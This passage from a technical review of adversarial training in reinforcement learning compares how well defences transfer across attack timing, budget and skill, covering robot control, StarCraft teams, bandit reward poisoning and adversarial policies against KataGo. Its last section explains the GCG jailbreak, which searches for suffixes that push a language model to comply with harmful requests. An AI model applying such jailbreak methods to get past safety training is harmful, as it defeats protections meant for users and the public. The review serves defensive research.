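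Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attack's timing matters, using the 2026 benchmark that varies when an attacker may act. Their agents control simulated robots from camera images. The scores below are averages over four tasks, several sizes of attack, five attack objectives and a random-noise control. The maximum score is 1.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer agent | Dreamer-InfoNCE agent |
|---|---|---|
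| All | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| First half of the episode | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.808 | 0.792 |
| Every 2nd | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| Every 4th | 0.937 | 0.909 |
| Every 6th | 0.955 | 0.932 |

Three of these attackers act on half the frames, and the one that starts early does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. That is plausible, but the scores also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a robot that falls over early spends more of the episode earning no reward, regardless of its memory.

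Damage drops sharply when the attacker disturbs every fourth frame instead of every second. The agent can evidently correct itself if enough clean frames arrive between attacks. The car has the same kind of threshold. If the attacker pushes at a random share $p$ of steps and the agent always corrects 0.2 m when off centre, the average drift away from the centre is $0.3p - 0.2$ m per step, so the car tends to return to the centre when $p$ is below two thirds and to leave the road when it is above.

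An attack confined to a short part of the episode can still do harm, though, and its timing matters. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) restricted their attacker to a few consecutive steps. Earlier attacks on "critical moments" had picked out separate steps across the episode, which requires an attacker who can interfere at arbitrary times. In robot simulations, the attacks on consecutive steps were as effective as the scattered ones.

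Both studies vary the timing of the test attack. Neither result shows what training on one kind of timing does for protection against another.

### Training on scattered steps

A direct test would train agents against attack windows of several lengths and test each agent on every length, as Hou and Liu did with pixel budgets. None of the training experiments below does this. They vary the share of attacked steps, the number of hostile actions or the way one attack follows another, often together with something else, so they provide only indirect evidence about window length.

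The closest study is *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), which attacked agents that were learning the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of every available action from the screen. The attacker altered each observation with a fixed probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0, using the one-step FGSM with a budget of 0.004. The attack began only after the agent's performance had roughly levelled off.

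At attack probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents got steadily worse and then recovered. At 0.8 and 1.0, they did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir then tested the agents by attacking every observation, with the same budget as in training. The policies trained under attack withstood this better than policies trained without attacks. Those trained at 0.2 and 0.4 also played almost as well as the original agents when they were not attacked.

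So training against an attacker that acted less than half the time gave some protection against one that acted all the time. It is hard to say how much, because the scores appear only in graphs and the agents trained at 1.0, which would have been the natural comparison, never regained their skill. The test attacker was also weak in that it took only a single gradient step, and the image experiments showed that a model can do well against FGSM and still be helpless against a better search.

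Attacking scattered steps is also quite different from attacking a continuous window. When each step is attacked with probability 0.4, an unbroken run of attacked steps lasts 1.7 steps on average, and the chance that ten given steps in a row are all attacked is about one in 10,000. These agents therefore usually saw an unaltered screen within a step or two. The experiment shows that training with frequent, very short interruptions can help against a constant attack in two simple games. It gives little evidence about how an agent trained against a continuous attack of fifty steps would handle one of a thousand.

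How an agent explored during training also made a difference. Some agents explored by occasionally choosing a random action, others by adding noise to their network's weights. The random-action agents took longer to recover but did better under constant attack in every case. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the slower recovery gave these agents more experience of attacked screens, but they had not yet tested this explanation.

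### When constant attack stops learning

The failures at 0.8 and 1.0 are the main argument for limiting the attacker's time. The most heavily attacked agents did badly afterwards even on clean screens, so the attack had destroyed skill they already had.

Behzadan and Munir offer a partial explanation. A deep Q-network learns from random samples of its stored past play, so attacked steps have to accumulate there before they affect learning much. This may explain the delay before the agents recovered at 0.2 and 0.4, but it does not explain why agents with far more stored attacked steps failed to recover.

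The lane example suggests another reason. If the attacker's push is too strong for the agent's current policy to counter, every episode ends off the road, and steering slightly better barely raises the return. If the attacker can push only briefly, better steering brings the car back to the centre sooner and raises the return more.

Developers who train teams of agents face the same problem. In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fixed the number of attacks in an episode because an unlimited attacker could destroy the team. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) varied how many team members the training attacker could hit at a time. For a team of eight soldiers, training against an attacker that hit three at once produced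 the most robust policy. When the attacker hit four, learning deteriorated, even though the teams had first practised without an attacker for a million steps.

### Teams that face a limited number of hostile actions

Both of those studies use battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each soldier in a team has its own policy, and the team fights an enemy that the game controls. The attacker takes over a soldier for one step and forces it to do what its own value estimates rate worst. Yuan and colleagues allowed eight such hostile actions per battle during training on one map. They then tested with between 6 and 14, using attackers from separate training runs. These are the percentages of battles won:

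| Hostile actions in the test | No adversarial training | Random attacks | One learned attacker | Yuan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 89.9 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 38.0 | 66.7 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 25.9 | 48.6 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 41.5 |

These attackers were allowed more hostile actions in testing than in training, and protection declined gradually as the number rose. At 14 actions, nearly twice the training limit, teams trained with the best method still won 41.5% of battles, against 2.8% without adversarial training. Yuan and colleagues trained no team at a limit of 14, so the exact share of the benefit retained is unknown, but it was at least about 40%. Training at that limit could have added at most 97.2 points, which would mean winning every battle, and training at the lower limit added 38.7. At 10 actions,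 the same calculation gives at least 62%.

The quality of the training attacker mattered as much as the limit on its actions. All the adversarially trained teams in the table faced the same number of attacks in training, yet their win rates against an attacker allowed 14 actions ranged from 10.0% to 41.5%. Yuan and colleagues' method keeps an archive of attackers that are damaging and different from one another, and trains the team against a selection from it. It also discourages attackers from using all their actions at the start of a battle, which makes each attacker harder to anticipate.

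The trained teams seem to have learned to recover from attacks. When an attacker drew one soldier away early in a battle, a team without adversarial training kept charging and took heavy losses. The trained team pulled back, waited for the missing soldier and regrouped. Later in the same battle, when the attacker interfered with the medic, its healthy soldiers moved forward to shield a dying one until he could get treatment. These habits deal with the consequences of an attack rather than the particular action the attacker forces, which may be why they still helped when there were more attacks.

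Limiting the number of hostile actions does not confine them to a short period, because the attacker can spread them out, and the archive method encourages this.

### From scattered attacks to bursts

Lee and colleagues tested attacks that come in short bursts. Their attacker takes over one soldier for a step, works out which teammates would change their behaviour most in response, and takes over those teammates for the next three steps. It does this once or twice per battle. It uses a planning model to predict how much harm a burst would do at each coming moment, so it can strike when the predicted harm is greatest.

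They compared teams trained in several ways, with average win rates (in percent) over six maps:

| Training | No attack | Scattered attacks on single soldiers | Bursts on several soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.7 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 97.0 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Bursts | 99.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Teams trained with Yuan and colleagues' method win 87.5% of battles against the kind of attacker they trained against and 59.1% against bursts. Comparison with the matched training in the table gives a retained benefit of about 36%, but this varies widely by map. It was 6% with three soldiers against three, and 92% on a map where a team without adversarial training already won 84.4% of its battles against bursts.

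Training on random attacks protected teams slightly better against bursts than training on the carefully selected archive of attackers, but much worse against scattered attacks. A team's score against its training attacker was again a poor guide to its score against a stronger one. Teams trained on bursts, the stronger attack, did better against scattered attacks than teams trained on scattered attacks.

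The attacks in training and testing differed in both timing and the number of soldiers attacked at once, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from each. Attacking several soldiers surely matters a good deal, because the others usually help when one soldier is attacked, and this attacker takes over those helpers. When Lee and colleagues limited the follow-up attack to a single soldier in training, the teams were less robust against the full attack.

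### Attacks linked over time

Two attackers can both act at every step and still differ greatly in how their moves add up. In the lane example, an attacker that pushes right and left on alternate steps achieves almost nothing. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study attackers whose moves must change gradually, like a wind that cannot reverse from one second to the next. If $p_t$ is the change the attacker makes at step $t$, it must satisfy

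$$\lVert p_t\rVert \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert \le \bar\varepsilon$$

The first limit, $\varepsilon$, is the ordinary attack budget. The second, $\bar\varepsilon$, limits how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next, and Liang and colleagues usually set it to a fifth of $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 0.3 m for the car, the push could change by at most 0.06 m per step, so going from full right to full left would take ten steps.

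The linked attacker has fewer options, so it is by definition the weaker threat model, but it often did more damage. Liang and colleagues attacked the observations of agents trained with the existing method WocaR-PPO, which prepares them for the worst change at each step without training an attacker. On all five simulated robots, the agent's return was 2% to 12% lower under the linked attacks than under the best unlinked ones.

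The unlinked attacker must have done less harm because its search fell short. Every linked attack is also a permitted unlinked attack, so a perfect unlinked attacker would do at least as much harm as a linked one. The actual unlinked attacker had more possibilities to search through and missed some of the most harmful. Loosening the link therefore made the attack less effective. The link had steered the search towards steady pushing in one direction, which is hard for a walking robot to balance against.

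Liang and colleagues then trained agents only against linked attackers and tested them against both kinds. Their method builds up a collection of agents and attackers, and trains each new agent against a mixture of the attackers found so far. On Humanoid, the most complicated robot, the resulting agent had a return of 2,864 under linked attacks on its observations and 2,787 under unlinked ones, compared with 1,974 and 2,236 for the WocaR-PPO agent. Training against the attacker with fewer options thus protected well against the one with more. It is unclear how much the linking contributed, because the training method differed too.

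The training attacker in that study acted at every step, and the agents still learned. Without an attack, the Humanoid agent's return was 5,772, about the same as its rivals'. Whether constant attack stops learning depends on how strong the attack is and whether the agent can find anything that works against it.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, did the opposite, training agents against unlinked attacks and testing them against linked ones. The agents steer a simulated ball or car for reward and incur a cost whenever they do something unsafe, such as crossing a boundary. The linked attacker may change its move by increasing amounts as the attack goes on, so the attack can escalate. The numbers below are average costs per episode under that attacker, and lower is better. TCRL, the paper's own method, trains the agent to limit the worst cost it could incur under attack and adds constraints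 meant to disrupt linked attacks.

| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unlinked attacks | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If TCRL is used as a proxy for matched training, unlinked training retained roughly 70% of the benefit on Ball-Circle, 88% on Ball-Run and 99% on Car-Run. On Car-Circle the costs are too close together for the ratio to be meaningful. Despite the 88% on Ball-Run, the agent's cost there was much higher under the linked attacker (29.3) than under the one it had trained against (4.6). The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.7 around the Ball-Circle average of 25.3.

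Another problem with using TCRL as the yardstick is that, on all four tasks, its agents earned more reward under the linked attack than with no attack. On Car-Run, for instance, the reward rose from 760 to 900 while the cost rose only from 0 to 0.2. The attacker was meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, with more weight on the reward, so it would apparently have done better by leaving the observations alone. A competent attacker would probably do more damage, so TCRL's lead may be smaller than it looks.

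In both studies the attacker acted throughout training and throughout the test, so the length of the attack did not vary. The only change was in how the attacker's moves related to one another.

### Preparing for constant attack and meeting a brief one

Real attackers may well act only intermittently. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, point out that an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often it can act. If a developer trains for the worst case, the test attacker is then weaker than the training attacker. The inequality guarantees that the agent does no worse than it would under the worst attack, but not that it does as well as it could. An agent trained to expect constant interference may be too cautious when there is little or none.

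Liu and colleagues therefore train a small set of policies instead of one. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a policy at random, favouring those that have earned the most reward so far. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, their agent had an average return of 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest attack they tried. The corresponding returns for WocaR-PPO were 4,156 and 2,722. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that switch on and off, periodically or at random, and their agent earned more reward on average than agents with a single fixed policy.

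The number of policies the agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps, falls well short of the best response to some attacker. For an episode of 20 steps, $2^H$ is more than a million. In their robot experiments, three policies or fewer were enough to beat the earlier methods. But the agent can take up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy, and because it changes policy only between episodes, it can't switch in response to an attack that starts and ends within one.

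## Agents trained against attackers with a smaller budget or less skill

An attacker that can act throughout an episode can still be weak, either because its changes have to be small or because it chooses them badly. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) studied both kinds of weakness in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They trained an agent against an attacker with a small budget and tested it against attackers with larger ones. In a separate experiment, they kept the budget fixed and made the attacker more skilful.

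### Falsified rewards at three budgets

Their agent plays bandit problems. On each of 500 steps, it picks one of five options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each arm has its own average reward between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent has to try the arms, find the one with the highest average and then keep choosing it.

The agent is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. It first trains on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from the record of its choices and rewards so far. Its parameters then stay fixed, so it learns about each new problem only from that record. An attacker that falsifies rewards therefore corrupts what the agent learns about that problem.

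The attacker falsifies each reward with probability 0.4. When it does, it adds a fixed amount $\phi_i$ that depends on the arm, and the budget $B$ limits the five amounts together:

$$\sqrt{\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2+\dots+\phi_5^2}\;\le\; B$$

The attacker's budget is a soft limit, enforced by a penalty in training. With a budget of 1, the attacker can make one arm seem 0.7 worse and another 0.7 better on the steps it falsifies. Averaged over all steps, this closes a gap of about 0.57 between the two arms. With a budget of 3, it can close a gap of 1.7, which is larger than the difference between any two arms, so an agent that simply averages its rewards can end up preferring the worst arm to the best.

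Sasnauskas and colleagues score agents by regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time:

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{h=1}^{500}\big(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_h}\big)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the true average of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_h}$ is the true average of the arm chosen at step $h$. Suppose the best arm averages 0.9. An agent that chooses an arm averaging 0.7 for 100 steps, and the best arm for the rest, has a regret of 20. An agent that chooses at random throughout would have a regret of about 167.

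These are the average regrets, with each model facing attackers trained against its own kind of model:

| Test budget | No adversarial training | Trained at budget 1 | Trained at budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 29.3 | not tested |
| 3 | 58.2 | 28.5 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 34.9 | not tested |

Against an attacker with a budget of 3, training at a budget of 1 lowered regret by 29.7, about 86% of the 34.5 reduction from training at a budget of 3.

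Oddly, the weak training hardly helped against the attacker used in training. At the training budget of 1, it lowered regret by only 2.3, which is within the noise, but at a budget of 3 it lowered regret by almost 30. A developer who tested only at the training budget would have concluded that the training was useless.

Large falsifications may be easier to spot. If an arm's genuine rewards cluster around 0.8 and the falsified ones around −1.3, an agent that has learned to expect falsification can rely on the cluster that contains more rewards. With a shift of 0.7, the clusters overlap and are harder to separate. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent that knows what bandit problems usually look like can discount implausible corruption. If so, the agent learned a general way to read falsified records, and the untrained model had the most to gain from it when the falsifications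 were large.

### How strong were the test attackers?

The attackers with a budget of 5 were probably undertrained. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, had a regret of 94.1 under its attacker at a budget of 3 but only 65.3 at a budget of 5. The regret of UCB, another standard method, fell from 88.7 to 50.5, even though a well-trained attacker can't do worse with a larger budget. All the test attackers had 20 rounds of training, which may not have been enough for the largest budget.

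Sasnauskas and colleagues found a similar result with random corruption, where they drew the five amounts at random within the budget and kept them fixed. At a budget of 5, the model trained at a budget of 1 had an average regret of 69.8, compared with 58.3 for the untrained model. The 95% intervals overlap (57 to 82 and 48 to 68), so the training may not have done harm, although the trained model also had higher average regret at budgets of 1 and 3.

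Random amounts did twice as much damage to the trained model (69.8) as the amounts the learned attacker chose (34.9). The learned attacker could have used those same random amounts, so it was far from the worst attack available. One reason may be that Sasnauskas and colleagues took their test attackers from a different training run, so they hadn't optimized any attacker against the exact model it faced.

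A fairer comparison uses each model's highest regret under any attack at a given budget. At a budget of 3, the highest regret is 63.5 for the untrained model, 38.5 for the weakly trained one and 38.7 for the matched one. Adversarial training helps less on this measure, but the weakly trained model benefits as much as the matched one. At a budget of 5, the highest regret is 61.7 for the untrained model and 69.8 for the weakly trained one, so there is no sign of protection. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that protection carries over to three times the training budget, but very little evidence that it carries over to five times.

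Training against random corruption also protects less than training against learned attackers. Under attackers trained against the untrained model at a budget of 3, regret was 59.7 without adversarial training, 40.3 after training on random amounts and 24.1 after training against learned attackers. Random training gave a little over half the improvement that learned attackers gave, even though the budget and the share of falsified steps were the same. A random attacker rarely makes the best arm look bad and a poor one look good at the same time, which is the combination that matters.

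### Training under attack without learning from it

Training against even a well-chosen attack doesn't protect an agent if its learning rule ignores the attack. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, showed this on two small grid worlds and on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task. Their attacker falsifies what the agent observes. One of their agents trained under attack, but the rule that updated its estimates of future reward used the true states and assumed no attack afterwards. When attacked after training, this agent did about as well as one with standard training. The attacks had changed which states it visited during training, but it still learned reward estimates for an environment without an attacker.

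Most of the protection in these tasks came from a rule the agent applied at test time. The agent keeps a list of every true state that could have produced its observations, looks up the worst outcome of each action across those states, and takes the action whose worst outcome is best. The rule protected the agent even when used with estimates that offered no protection by themselves. But it slows every decision, and on one of the grid worlds it made the agent too cautious when no attacker was present.

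This kind of protection depends on the assumed budget. The agent lists the possible true states based on the largest change it assumes the attacker can make. If the real attacker can make a larger change, the list may omit the true state, and the rule then doesn't account for it.

### Limiting the training attacker on purpose

Agents learn much more from trained attackers than from random ones, but the strongest attacker available isn't always the best one to train against. On the narrow bridge described earlier, a strong enough attack leaves the agent nothing to learn, and a budget low enough for the bridge would be too low everywhere else. Schott and colleagues therefore set the size of the attack separately for each situation, according to how much reward the agent could still earn.

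They call an attack reward-preserving if it satisfies

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Each $Q$ is the best return an agent could get from its current state and action if it had adapted perfectly to the conditions. The conditions are no attack for $Q_{\text{clean}}$, the strongest permitted attack for $Q_{\text{worst}}$, and the limited attack for $Q_{\text{attacked}}$. Suppose the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one. With $\alpha=0.6$, the attacker must leave it able to earn at least 68. A large falsification might satisfy this on open ground, but only a small one would on the bridge.

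Nobody can calculate these returns exactly for a neural network, so a second network estimates them, using a slightly out-of-date copy of the agent in place of a perfect one. At each step the method tries 40 attack sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that the estimate allows. It then draws the attack size at random from a distribution that keeps about 99% of attacks within that limit. The average attack is only about a fifth of the limit, so the agent trains mostly on mild attacks and occasionally on severe ones.

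Limiting the attacker in this way can change which route the agent learns to take. For example, suppose crossing a bridge earns 10 without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack, while a detour earns 8 without an attack and 2.5 under the strongest one. If the training attacker always goes up to its limit, each route is worth roughly $\alpha$ times its clean return plus $1-\alpha$ times its worst return. With $\alpha=0.6$, the bridge is worth 6 and the detour 5.8, so the agent learns to use the bridge and earns nothing when it later faces a full-strength attacker. With $\alpha=0.5$, the bridge is worth 5 and the detour 5.25, so the agent learns the safer route. Schott and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They also show that if the strongest attack reduces all rewards to zero everywhere, the limited attack never changes which route is best, so the agent can learn to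 recover from attacks but not to avoid dangerous places.

Setting $\alpha$ too low causes the opposite problem. In a small grid world with deadly squares near the path to the goal, an agent that planned for the worst possible movements never went to the goal, but one that used $\alpha=0.3$ did.

In the running task HalfCheetah, values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns over the whole range of test attacks, and 0.6 was best. Under the main attack, the agent trained at 0.6 did better than agents trained on attacks of one size or of random sizes, and it also ran better with no attack. This evidence comes from a single task with three training runs per setting. It is also weak evidence about stronger attackers, because the largest test attack had a size of 0.2, while the training attacks could reach 0.3 and occasionally 0.5. The experiment supports the idea that varying the attack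 to suit the situation makes better use of a given budget.

Unlike the bandit agent, Schott and colleagues' agents trained against attacks of one fixed size coped poorly with larger ones. A large falsified reward can be recognizable as false, and 60% of the bandit agent's rewards are still genuine. When an attacker falsifies every observation of a running robot, the agent has no genuine majority to rely on, and larger changes leave it with less usable information.

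### A restricted attacker can learn faster

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) show in *Shielded Analysis* that limiting an attacker always makes it less dangerous when the players are perfect, but not necessarily when the attacker is still learning.

The study uses a game in which an attacker moves through a network of five computers. The attacker can spread to a neighbouring machine or destroy one it has entered, and the defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect or repair machines. The defender must always keep at least three machines running, and at least one of the database and the backup server must remain intact and out of the attacker's control. The defender's winning region is the set of positions from which it can meet both requirements forever, whatever the attacker does. The game has 150,000 positions, few enough for a computer to find this region exactly.

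Taking moves away from the attacker cannot shrink the winning region, because any plan that worked before still works. Here, limiting the attacker to two acts of destruction enlarged the region from 20,526 positions to 23,730.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then had an attacker and a defender learn by playing each other for 3,000 episodes, with both confined to moves that kept the defender's guarantee intact. They measured the share of machines that stayed clean. The defender facing the unrestricted attacker at first kept more than 75% of machines clean, and it did better than the defender facing the restricted attacker until about episode 1,769. The order then reversed, and the final shares were 47.5% against the unrestricted attacker and 53.9% against the restricted one.

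The reason is how the attacker explores. Only five of its 15 actions spread to a new machine and so can reduce the number of clean ones. Destroying a machine it already controls doesn't change that number. An unrestricted attacker that tries actions at random therefore picks a useful kind of action a third of the time. Once the restricted attacker has used up its two acts of destruction, the five destructive actions are no longer available, and the share rises to half.

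Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect with robots, where attackers forced to push steadily did more damage than attackers that could choose freely. A developer with limited computation may therefore get a stronger training attacker by restricting its moves, as long as the attacker would mostly have wasted time on the excluded ones. The defender may still not cope with an unrestricted attacker. Hsain and Almuhammadi never tested a defender from one game against the attacker from the other.

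### The same budget with more skill

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested a more skilled attacker with the same budget of 3. Their ordinary attacker adds the same amount to an arm every time. The adaptive attacker is a transformer that reads the record of the game so far, so it can respond to the agent. For example, it might leave an arm alone until the agent starts to favour it.

| Training attacker | Regret, fixed amounts | Regret, adaptive attacker |
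|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Fixed amounts | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Adaptive | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against an attacker that falsifies rewards by fixed amounts retained about 16% of the benefit against the adaptive attacker, with an interval of about 20 percentage points either way, so the result could be chance. The share was nearer 40% when the attackers falsified 10% or 20% of rewards instead of 40%. All three shares are well below the 86% retained when the attacker's budget tripled. An agent trained against fixed amounts can learn to look for two clusters of rewards, which an attacker that changes its falsifications as it goes need not produce.

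Training against the adaptive attacker protected against both attackers, as expected from the inequality for nested attackers, since an adaptive attacker can always choose to add fixed amounts. But regret was higher against fixed amounts (38.0 instead of 22.8) and with no attack (21.3 instead of 13.8).

### Overfitting to a fixed attacker

An agent that trains against one unchanging opponent can do well by learning that opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that practises against a player who always chooses rock will learn to choose paper every time. It then beats that player in every game, but loses every game to an opponent who has the same three moves, has watched the agent play, and chooses scissors.

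Retraining an agent against each new opponent doesn't help if it forgets how to beat the old ones. In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent moves from paper to rock to scissors and back to paper. The safe strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, but training doesn't favor this strategy until the agent has to face all three opponents at once.

Researchers test a defended agent for this weakness by freezing it and training a new attacker against it. Because the agent no longer changes, they can treat it as part of the environment and train the attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning. The most thorough tests of this kind come from the board game Go.

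### Attacks on Go programs

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture enemy groups by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker gets KataGo to form a group of stones in a closed loop, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs.

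Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether adversarial training could remove the weakness. Go suits the question well because every attacker has the same legal moves, so a later attacker can be stronger only by being better at finding mistakes. The task also remains possible under attack, since a good player can beat these attackers easily.

Each new attacker trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of the defended program. It could query the program's network for its response to any position, but it couldn't see the network's parameters. The table gives some of the results. "Visits" measures how much the defended program searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work by the research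 organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New loop attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 |
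| After nine rounds of training | The same | 4,096 | 4 |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the loop attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker until it won again with a slight variation on the same trick. The developers added the new positions to the training games, but another attacker then beat the updated program with a larger and more stretched loop.

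Another attacker found a different weakness. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. Finding this attack took about 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

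### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo against the original attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat that attacker in more than 95% of games.

With a moderate amount of search, each version of the program could usually still beat all the earlier attackers, so the contest didn't go round in circles like the rock-paper-scissors example. This was partly because the program's training data still contained games against those attackers. Yet the next attacker nearly always found a new version of the loop. The versions differed in the loop's size and position and in the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice such differences and find every version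 about equally easy to defend against. The program had learned to handle each version it met without learning that loops of stones can be captured in general.

After the ninth and last round, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker. It had no access to the intermediate programs and used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 visits. At low levels of search, it learned to beat the defended program sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

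The defence looks much better when the program searches more. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games, even after 1,401 days of processor time, whereas the original attacker had beaten the undefended program 97% of the time. A tester with only the separately trained attacker would have judged the defence a success. But the last attacker in the series, whose training took 26% as much computation as the defended program's and far more than the other attacker's, still won 42% of games when the program searched sixteen times as much. Nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat at high levels of search, but the apparent gain in safety depends heavily on how much effort the tester puts into the attack.

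We can't calculate a retained benefit here, because that would need a program trained successfully against the final attackers, and nobody produced one. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently from KataGo's network, and a retrained loop attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

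Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker took far less computation than creating that attacker. They therefore think a large enough collection of different attacks might close the gap, much as Yuan and colleagues' archive of varied attackers did better than a single learned one in StarCraft. The obstacle is producing the collection, because training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders over the nine rounds.

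## Language models trained on short attack strings and tested on long ones

Producing the attacks also takes up much of the compute used in adversarial training for language models. An adversarial suffix can be any length. Longer ones tend to break models more often, but finding them takes more memory and time, so developers would like training on short suffixes to protect against long ones.

Fu, Ding, Zhang and Wang argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that to resist suffixes of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length is of order $\sqrt{M}$. Doubling the training length should therefore protect against suffixes four times as long. For example, if training at 10 tokens protects against 50, training at 20 should protect against 200. "Of order" leaves out a constant factor, so the claim doesn't imply that training at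 10 tokens protects against 100.

### How GCG finds a suffix

Most of the experiments use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker picks a harmful request $r$ and a target $t$, which is the opening of a compliant answer. GCG then searches for the suffix $s$ that makes the target most probable:

$$\min_{s}\; -\log p_\theta(t \mid r, s)$$

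At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for the tokens in the suffix. It tries a batch of new suffixes, each with one token replaced, and keeps the best.

Fu and colleagues ran 150 of these steps for each suffix in training and 500 in testing, so their test attacker used longer searches as well as longer suffixes. They trained each model to answer the attacked requests with one of four stock refusals. To keep the models useful, they also trained them on ordinary instructions with normal answers. Each batch contained 8 attacked requests and 56 ordinary instructions. Over 125 batches, they trained each model on only 1,000 attacked requests.

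### A transformer simple enough to solve

The paper's theory covers a one-layer linear transformer that does regression from examples in its prompt, because nobody can solve this training problem exactly for a real language model. This regression is a simple case of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from its prompt without changing its parameters.

Each prompt has a hidden rule, a random list of weights $w$. The prompt contains $N$ examples $x_i$, each a list of $d$ numbers, with labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$. It ends with a query $x_q$, and the model has to predict $w^\top x_q$. With the starting parameters that Fu and colleagues assume, the model's prediction is

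$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^{\top} A\, x_q$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $A$ is a matrix that training adjusts. The model compares the query with each example and adds up the labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query.

The attacker's suffix is $M$ more examples placed just before the query. They have correct labels, but the attacker can then move each $x_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. This limit represents the fixed vocabulary from which an attacker of a language model has to pick each token. The attacker here wants any wrong answer, whereas a jailbreak aims at a particular kind of answer.

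Ideally, training would minimize the error under the worst such suffix. That error has no convenient formula, because the attacker's changes get multiplied by each other and by the rest of the prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound on it. They split the error into parts and let the attacker maximize each part separately, which can only overstate the damage. With their starting parameters, the loss becomes

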